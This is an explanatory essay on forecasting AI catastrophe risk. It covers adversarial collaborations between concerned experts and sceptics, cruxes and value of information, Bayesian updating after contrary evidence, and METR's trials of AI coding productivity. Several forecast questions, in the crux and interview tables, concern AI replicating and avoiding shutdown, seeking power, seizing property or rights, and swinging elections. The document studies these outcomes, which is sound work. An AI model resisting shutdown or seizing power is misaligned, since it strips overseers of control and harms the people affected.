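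The sceptics' value of information for the METR question was low mainly because their median forecast for a "yes" was 1 percent. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated it with the concerned group's probabilities, it was about 120 times higher. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, the sceptics will be much more surprised than they expect, so this is a natural question for the two sides to bet on.

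### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median forecasts for eight of the cruxes, all due by 2030. The last two columns show the median share of the maximum value of information.

| Crux | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Information (concerned) | Information (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
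| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
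| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw this as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than as a reason to follow the crowd. If so, someone still has to work out what evidence would convince those people. Such an indicator can also widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower a 30 percent forecast to 15 percent if the alignment researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would keep the same forecast either way and thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds.

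Otherwise, the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can align AI, and the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI seizing power in practice. An agreed theoretical solution to the alignment problem would have cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2 percent and left the sceptics' unchanged. The exact ranking isn't reliable because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew their sample many times, the top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most others was largely noise.

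An impressive achievement can be a weak crux. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve one of the famous mathematical problems before 2030, but by their own account such a success should barely change their views on risk. The sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12 percent with such a success and 0.10 percent without it.

Another question was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. The answer is close to yes now that AI has drawn level on ForecastBench, but knowing it was also worth almost nothing to either side. Much of the news about AI consists of milestones like these, which can surprise everyone without changing a dispute about catastrophe.

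### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the sides misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things later, or had different worldviews.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. When the organisers asked everyone for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what that side had written. However, the organisers gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and three sessions with outside experts, while the concerned group got no comparable course in scepticism. It is also fairly common for people to keep their views after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had done so, found that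 only about 34 percent reported a clear change of belief.

Different expectations for 2030 also explain little of the disagreement, at least when each question is considered separately. But nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises together. Someone who would dismiss any one surprise might take five seriously, and the surprises would probably come together, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to be able to write better AI.

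Expectations for the longer term matter more. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found these dates hard to interpret, because the question doesn't make clear whether humans who defer to trustworthy AI advisers count as displaced.

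The two groups came closest to agreeing when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and typical well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

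The last row shows a total risk of 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics' column adds to more than 100 because each figure is a separate median. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3000, so this near-agreement deserves little weight as a prediction. It does show that the sceptics weren't complacent, and several of them called even a 1 percent risk of extinction high.

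The gap narrows because the range of outcomes is wider as well as because the period is longer. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics' for this wide range of outcomes, but more than 150 times theirs for existential catastrophe. The sceptics doubted above all that AI would kill nearly everyone. They gave a 1 percent chance that it would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, while the concerned group gave 32 percent.

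Different habits of reasoning lie behind these numbers. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at even odds, the sceptics' method gives a 3 percent chance of extinction and the concerned participants' method gives 97 percent. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

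### Build questions from interviews

If good cruxes are rare, a systematic search might find more of them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. Next they imagined that the event had or hadn't happened, and named another event that would matter in that case. The result is a tree in which each branch has its own estimate of the final risk.

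The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria. For example, a vague worry about AI taking over public administration became a list of thresholds, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The team compared these questions with 13 from the interviews.

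| Question | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI takes away rights or property through administrative systems | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from a forecasting site: success of OpenAI's alignment project | 0.28% |

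Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. The popular questions focused on the speed of AI progress. Harm caused by AI made up 20 percent of the topics in the interview set, compared with only 7 percent in the set from the sites.

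The method clearly finds better questions than picking popular ones from forecasting sites, but this is a weak test because those sites don't select questions for this purpose. The scores in the table are averages over eight people, so one forecaster with an unusual view can raise them a lot, and they aren't comparable with the medians from the adversarial collaboration. All eight were relatively sceptical about extinction, and the interviewed experts seemed to care more about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The process also took a lot of resources, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each.

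### What would count as AI research taking off

The dispute over self-improvement is a better target for early indicators than the one over extinction, because an answer could come within a few years. In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey on self-improvement that it had conducted with the institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

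The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Participants then forecast it again, assuming that AI had passed various tests of research ability by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. A score above human level on RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference to either group's forecast. Many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

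METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose a superforecaster with the median views, who forecasts 8 percent now and 18 percent if AI succeeds, gave success a 30 percent chance. Their forecast after a failure would have to be (8 − 0.3 × 18) ÷ 0.7, or 3.7 percent. The experts' median hardly depends on the result, so the gap would widen to about 16 points. It is unclear why the experts' median changes so little. They may have been almost certain that AI would pass the test, they may have thought passing it would matter little, or individual changes may have cancelled out.

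The groups disagreed far more about consequences. The survey asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median forecast was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Experts mostly took such acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to contain its effects. The same division separates *AI 2027* from Narayanan and Kapoor, so even a clear answer about research speed would not settle the argument about society.

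### What makes an indicator poor

A simple formula helps someone choosing between two views. If p is the probability they give the first view, and a and b are the chances that the two views give the indicator, then:

expected shift in p = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|

The table applies this to questions from the adversarial collaboration. It assumes an onlooker who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right and treats each group's median as its view.

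| Indicator | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment, by 2030 | 80% | 10% | 35 points |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 20.5 points |
| Testers find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown, by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 12 points |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs, by 2030 | 65% | 70% | 2.5 points |
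| AI causes two disasters of increasing size, by 2030 | 5% | 0.25% | 2.4 points |

The coding and disaster questions are poor indicators because both groups expected the same answers, yes for coding and no for disaster. The question about mandatory tests is the best indicator, although neither group's median risk estimate depended on it. The answer would help an onlooker decide which group understands the next few years better, but that group would not necessarily deserve more trust about 2100.

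The growth question has a large expected shift, but it may not resolve until 2070, too late to guide decisions about AI, and people disagree about what a yes would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, for instance because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since an economy could hardly grow that fast unless someone had AI under control, and four saw no effect. McCaslin and colleagues' highest-scoring question also had a distant deadline, 2050.

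Some indicators are easy to game. One participant in METR's survey expected developers to train their models towards RE-Bench, perhaps unintentionally, which would raise scores without a broad gain in research skill. Indicators that rely on opinion can also be influenced by the choice of judges. A panel chosen by the concerned side was to decide whether the alignment problem had been solved, which may be why the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast.

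Loose wording can spoil even the best crux. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one interpretation of the shutdown criterion is much harder to meet than the rest of the METR question, because a leading model that runs only on specialised hardware would need the skills of a team of engineers to keep itself running elsewhere. A sceptic in the study objected that AI might meet all the criteria "but only barely". People who expect danger will imagine AI meeting the criteria in an alarming way, while people who don't will imagine it meeting them only on a technicality, so they can seem to disagree about the implications of one event when they are picturing different events.

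People are also bad at predicting how they will react to new evidence. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 percent if AI caused two growing disasters. On a version of the question that took an hour, the median was 17 percent, so the disasters went from raising the forecast to lowering it. Concerned participants also predicted that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because politicians had begun to pay attention. A forecaster should therefore take time to work out what each result would mean, record the reasons with the numbers, and ask someone from the rival camp to do the same.

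## Update when the evidence goes against your view

A contrary indicator is an early indicator whose result fits a rival view better than a person's own view. Bayes' rule shows how far the person should update, but only if they estimate the probabilities honestly, which is hard after a disappointment.

### From a contrary result to a new forecast

A forecaster can work through a contrary indicator in five steps:

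1. Write down what each view predicted, if possible before the result comes out.
2. Estimate how probable the result was on each view, and divide to get the likelihood ratio.
3. Allow for the chance that the indicator was faulty.
4. Check whether the result overlaps with evidence already in the forecast.
5. Revise the forecast, and record the reasons with the new number.

Suppose someone gives fast AI progress a 30 percent chance and slow progress a 70 percent chance. A test then produces a result that had a 20 percent chance of occurring if progress is fast and a 50 percent chance if it is slow.

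Old odds: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43  
Likelihood ratio: 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40  
New odds: 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.17, or a 15 percent chance of fast progress

People often do only half of the second step. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, the blogger Jason Collins notes that experts seldom asked how likely an event was if their own view was wrong. Without that number, a forecaster can't use the 20 percent to update. If the slow view had also given the result a 20 percent chance, the forecast should have stayed at 30 percent.

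The test may also have been a bad one, for instance because its answers had leaked into the models' training data. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the test is uninformative, in which case the result had a 40 percent chance on either view:

On the fast view: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26  
On the slow view: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47  
Likelihood ratio: 0.26 ÷ 0.47 = 0.55

The forecast now falls to 19 percent instead of 15, so serious doubt about the test changes the result by less than five points. To stay close to 30 percent, the forecaster would have to be almost sure that the test was uninformative. Even a 90 percent chance of that would bring the forecast down to 28 percent.

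If a second test also disappoints, the size of the update depends on how much the two tests overlap. If the second result is independent of the first and has the same likelihood ratio, the forecast drops from 15 to 6 percent. But if both tests use many of the same tasks, anyone who knew the first result would have expected the second. Given the first result, the second might have had an 80 percent chance on the fast view and a 90 percent chance on the slow one, in which case the forecast drops only to 13 percent.

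### What the opposite result would have meant

If the test had gone the other way, the forecast should have risen. The opposite result had an 80 percent chance on the fast view and 50 percent on the slow one, which would have raised the forecast to 41 percent. As with the cruxes in the previous section, the two possible forecasts must average to the present one. The disappointing result had an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 41 percent, so:

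0.41 × 14.6 + 0.59 × 40.7 = 30.0 percent

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise your confidence in a forecast, not seeing it must lower your confidence. The two changes needn't be equally large, because a small rise that is likely to happen can balance a large fall that is unlikely.

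Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and also a virtuous one, on the grounds that witches try to appear good. Anyone who attended a single trial heard only one of these arguments and might have found it reasonable, but Spee attended many and saw that no behaviour could have counted in a woman's favour.

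People make the same mistake when arguing about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying, roughly, that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by treating every failure of an AI system as proof of its limits and every success as memorisation.

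A milder version of this mistake, which is easy to miss, is to doubt a test only when its result disappoints. Suppose the forecaster with the 30 percent forecast does this. A bad result lowers the forecast to 19 percent, while a good one raises it to 41, although the same doubt should have held it to 37. On average the forecast ends at about 32 percent, so each new test can be expected to add about two points whether or not progress is fast. The doubt is reasonable, but it has to apply to good results as well as bad ones.

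### Changes of mind that someone can see coming

Carlsmith wrote the essay after noticing that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected better models. If they could foresee the model and their reaction to it, they should have been more worried beforehand.

The argument concerns the average change, not its direction. In Carlsmith's example, someone in 2023 gives an 80 percent chance that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so their present estimate should be:

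0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent

This person will probably become more worried, since there is an 80 percent chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points. That is no reason to raise it now, because the 20 percent chance of a 32-point fall exactly balances the chance of a rise.

The trouble starts when the same person imagines GPT-6 from a distance and puts the risk at only 20 percent if it turns out to be frightening. Their overall estimate is then 18 percent. When they meet the real system, it jumps to 50. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet. Before GPT-6 exists, this person would agree to sell, in the event that it is frightening, a ticket for $30 that pays $100 after a catastrophe, since they expect the ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the winnings.)

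Carlsmith made this mistake in a report that put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent. The report also gave a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8 percent if it did. Carlsmith realised that anyone facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion would be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk suggests, and soon more than doubled the 5 percent estimate.

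Carlsmith argues that gut feeling responds to what is concrete and close. Young men who enlist may know that friends will die, but the trenches still shock them. In April 2023, Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made it feel more plausible that we live in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier, and Carlsmith had agreed, so the paper added almost no new information.

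One objection is that fear is often less reliable when the danger is close. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely after boarding, but shouldn't raise their estimate at home because of that. Carlsmith accepts this and says that when to trust the fear is a matter of judgement, but he generally trusts the later self, who will have seen more. This is the weakest part of the argument, because probability theory can't distinguish insight from panic. A forecaster who expects to become more worried can at least try to name what they will have learned by then. If they can't name anything, their only reason to update now is that they trust the feeling.

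A probability p must equal its average future value, which limits the chance of a large increase. If p has a chance q of growing to x times its size, that average is at least q × x × p, so q can't exceed 1/x. A person at 1 percent should therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to ever reaching 10 percent.

This is demanding for anyone with an extreme view. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give less than a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1 percent. If seeing an impressive new model would raise their estimate that far, they should have thought such a model almost impossible. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1 percent chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99 percent.

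Some people with moderate views should expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith uses an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat heads downriver with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely and a catastrophe unlikely is in a similar position as AGI approaches. But the example only explains a rise from 8 to 10 percent. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50 percent when no sign appears has either learned something else or started with the wrong estimate.

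If the old estimate was careless, Carlsmith advises admitting it and moving to the best current number. Staying near a bad forecast to look consistent prolongs the error.

### Revise a side assumption or rescue the theory?

After a contrary result, a forecaster can also keep the main view and blame something else, which is sometimes right. A forecast almost never follows from a broad view alone. It also depends on other assumptions, for example that the leading company releases its best model, or that a test measures what its makers intended. A failed forecast therefore shows only that the broad view or at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

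The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). Scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The repair is progressive if the new version makes new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only explains away the failure. For example, someone could respond to observations that contradict Newton's laws by saying that all bodies obey the laws except for seventeen, but the laws would then predict less than before.

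In Lakatos's imaginary case, a planet strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet should be, and builds a telescope to look for it. When nothing appears, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. Each repair is legitimate because it gives people something new to look for, and finding it would strongly support Newton's theory. But if the searches kept failing, the repairs would look more and more like attempts to protect the theory from the evidence.

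Scientists have also been right to keep theories they couldn't reconcile with the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, if the Earth circles the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year. The shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Astronomers also knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one, although in this case the theory was wrong.

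Both examples show that the test's lack of a deadline is a weakness. Someone who has to make decisions about AI this decade can't wait three centuries, so the repair should include a deadline.

Finding an explanation that reconciles the result with your view doesn't cancel the update either. In the worked example, the fast view gave the disappointing result a 20 percent chance. Suppose 15 of those 20 percentage points came from the possibility that the leading company was holding back its best model. After the result, if the fast view is right, there is a 75 percent chance that the company is doing so. But the 20 percent used in the likelihood ratio already includes this possibility, so the forecast still falls to 15 percent.

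The forecaster can regain confidence in the fast view if the repair leads to a new prediction that comes true. Suppose it implies that a much stronger model will appear within six months. The forecaster gives this a 75 percent chance if the fast view is right and a 10 percent chance if the slow view is right. If the model appears, the forecaster's confidence in the fast view should rise from 15 to about 56 percent, and if it doesn't, that confidence should fall to about 5 percent. The same standard applies to someone who expects slow progress. If an AI completes a month-long project and they reply that its results were unusually easy to check, they should predict that AI will keep failing at projects whose results are hard to check, and say for how long.

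### How experts explain their misses

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock studied how political experts updated their beliefs after being wrong. The experts had said beforehand how likely events were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, so Tetlock could calculate how much Bayes' rule required them to update. He divided them into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. According to Collins, foxes who were surprised by an outcome updated by about 59 percent of the required amount, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Some experts updated in the wrong direction.

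An expert who is 80 percent sure of the fast view should drop to 62 percent after seeing the result in the worked example. At the average rates of updating Tetlock found, a fox would drop only to 69 percent and a hedgehog only to 76 percent.

The experts also had explanations for their misses. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three: they were wrong only on timing, the predicted outcome almost happened, or they had bad luck. Each of these can be true, so it helps to ask how much of the original forecast would still hold if it were.

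A forecaster might give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2030, and 95 percent eventually. If 2027 ends without AGI, that 20 percent is ruled out and the remaining 80 percent has to be rescaled. Without other news, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50 to 38 percent (30 ÷ 80), while the chance that it ever arrives falls only from 95 to 94 percent (75 ÷ 80). The forecaster can therefore reasonably defend the belief that AGI is coming by saying they were wrong only on timing, but that doesn't justify leaving the 2030 forecast unchanged.

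A near miss can also be evidence for a forecaster's view. If a forecaster who expects fast progress predicts that AI will pass at least 50 out of 100 tasks, and it passes 48, that result may still have been more likely if progress is fast than if it is slow. But a forecaster who takes credit for near misses should also take less credit for narrow successes, such as a score of 51.

The 20 percent in the worked example was already the chance of bad luck, so bad luck needs no separate allowance. It also quickly becomes a less plausible explanation as such results accumulate. Three independent results of this kind would have less than a 1 percent chance on the fast view and about a 12 percent chance on the slow one, and would reduce a forecast of 30 percent to 3 percent.

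Sometimes all the main views are wrong. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s American conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, while liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing it back towards Stalinism. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the change.

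If both sides had given such reforms a 2 percent chance, the likelihood ratio between them would have been 1, and neither should have gained on the other. The low number was the important evidence, because it suggested that a third view was missing. A forecaster can prepare for this by reserving some probability for views nobody has thought of. Suppose two camps start with 45 percent each and "something else" starts with 10 percent. If a surprise has a 2 percent chance under each camp's view and a 20 percent chance under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises to 53 percent after the surprise happens.

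Scientists are not obviously better at changing their minds, even after designing a test together with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. A yes didn't always mean that the respondent's own beliefs had changed. No scholar thought the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent hadn't changed their view enough.

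These figures don't prove stubbornness, because some of the projects had inconclusive results and a mediator of several thought no finding had justified a complete change of mind. The sample also probably makes the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project. Still, if the results had favoured each side about equally often, they should have gone against some of the 29. Scholars whose results went against them may have been less willing to take part in the survey, or scholars may have read the same results differently. One participant advised writing down every prediction and conditional belief in advance, which would make it possible to tell these explanations apart.

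### Overreacting to one result

Someone determined not to be stubborn can overreact to new evidence. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The less skilled tended either to re-enter their first forecast or to make rare, large revisions.

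People who updated in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Shrinking every update would therefore not necessarily make a person accurate. Frequent updaters, by contrast, looked at more information and improved over time. There is some evidence that making smaller updates does help, since training in probability made forecasters more accurate partly by reducing the size of their updates. But most of these questions resolved within months, and a single AI result may justify a larger update than a typical day's political news.

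Small updates can add up to a large one. A result with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers a 30 percent forecast only to about 26 percent. Someone who waits for one decisive result may dismiss every result of that size, even though ten independent ones would lower the forecast to 4 percent.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared forecasters with a benchmark for excessive movement developed by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If a forecast starts at p and each update follows Bayes' rule, the squares of all its changes should add up, on average, to no more than p × (1 − p). For a forecast of 30 percent, the limit is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A change of 10 points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, so someone who moves 10 points every month reaches the limit after 21 months. By then the question should, on average, be settled. If the forecast is about 2040 and is still moving between 20 and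 40 percent at that point, the forecaster has probably been reacting to noise.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out a similar limit for a forecast that moves back and forth between two values. A rise from 20 to 30 percent can have at most a 2/3 chance, and a fall from 30 to 20 at most 7/8, so ten such rises, each followed by such a fall, have less than a 0.5 percent chance. Yet Carlsmith and many others report that their worry swings from day to day. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, an average of estimates made on several days is a better forecast than one made just after reading the news.

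## When progress is faster or slower than forecast

Since early 2025, some measurements of how much AI speeds up programming and research have been higher than forecast, and others have been lower. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have responded in dated public statements, so anyone can check how they updated their views.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

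In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

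| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, which rules out anything like the speed-up the experts expected. The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They were wrong mainly about how AI would affect their speed, and they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

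Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that AI didn't follow. AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might have saved time. Becker and colleagues thought better models could soon speed up even the developers in the study.

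AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the team's model and "downlift", evidently the slowdown METR had just reported from its trial.

The trial also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of a long delay between a capability and its benefits. But it gives less support to their explanation, which stresses how slowly users learn. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest, and the first 30 to 50 hours of practice made no clear difference. A more convincing cause of the slowdown is the AI's unreliability, which better models can fix.

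### One estimate too low, another too high

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, a speed-up of 1.2 times (1 ÷ 0.82), and the new ones took 4 percent less, a speed-up of 1.04 times (1 ÷ 0.96). Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR thinks these figures are too low because many developers who were enthusiastic about AI didn't take part. Some refused to do half their work without it, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

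A rough calculation shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose the new developers held back a fifth of their work, measured by how long it takes without AI, and that AI would have done that fifth instantly:

Time with AI: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.77  
Speed-up: 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3

The missing tasks would have to make up about three quarters of the work to bring the speed-up to 4 in this way. The gain could be larger than measured because the keenest users were absent, but METR judged that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

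Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold speed-up in a Slack poll of 130 people in April 2026. By October, staff using the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

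Such surveys probably give estimates that are too high. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have it build a dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project.

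METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

The survey responses can also be roughly corrected for exaggeration. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 for March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working at 0.84 times their normal speed with AI (1 ÷ 1.19). The recalled gain is about 1.5 times the measured one. If respondents exaggerated by the same factor when they reported a gain of 2 for March 2026, the true figure was about 1.3. The correction is crude because the two groups did different work and the survey question was about value. But 1.3 is much closer to the second trial's result than to the claims of Anthropic's staff.

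### How the *AI 2027* team's dates moved

The table tracks the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI. AGI here means AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a new model, and AI's scores on research tasks |
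| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the finished model |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: model corrections and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the next model |
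| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The next model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New ways of estimating the Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | Same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

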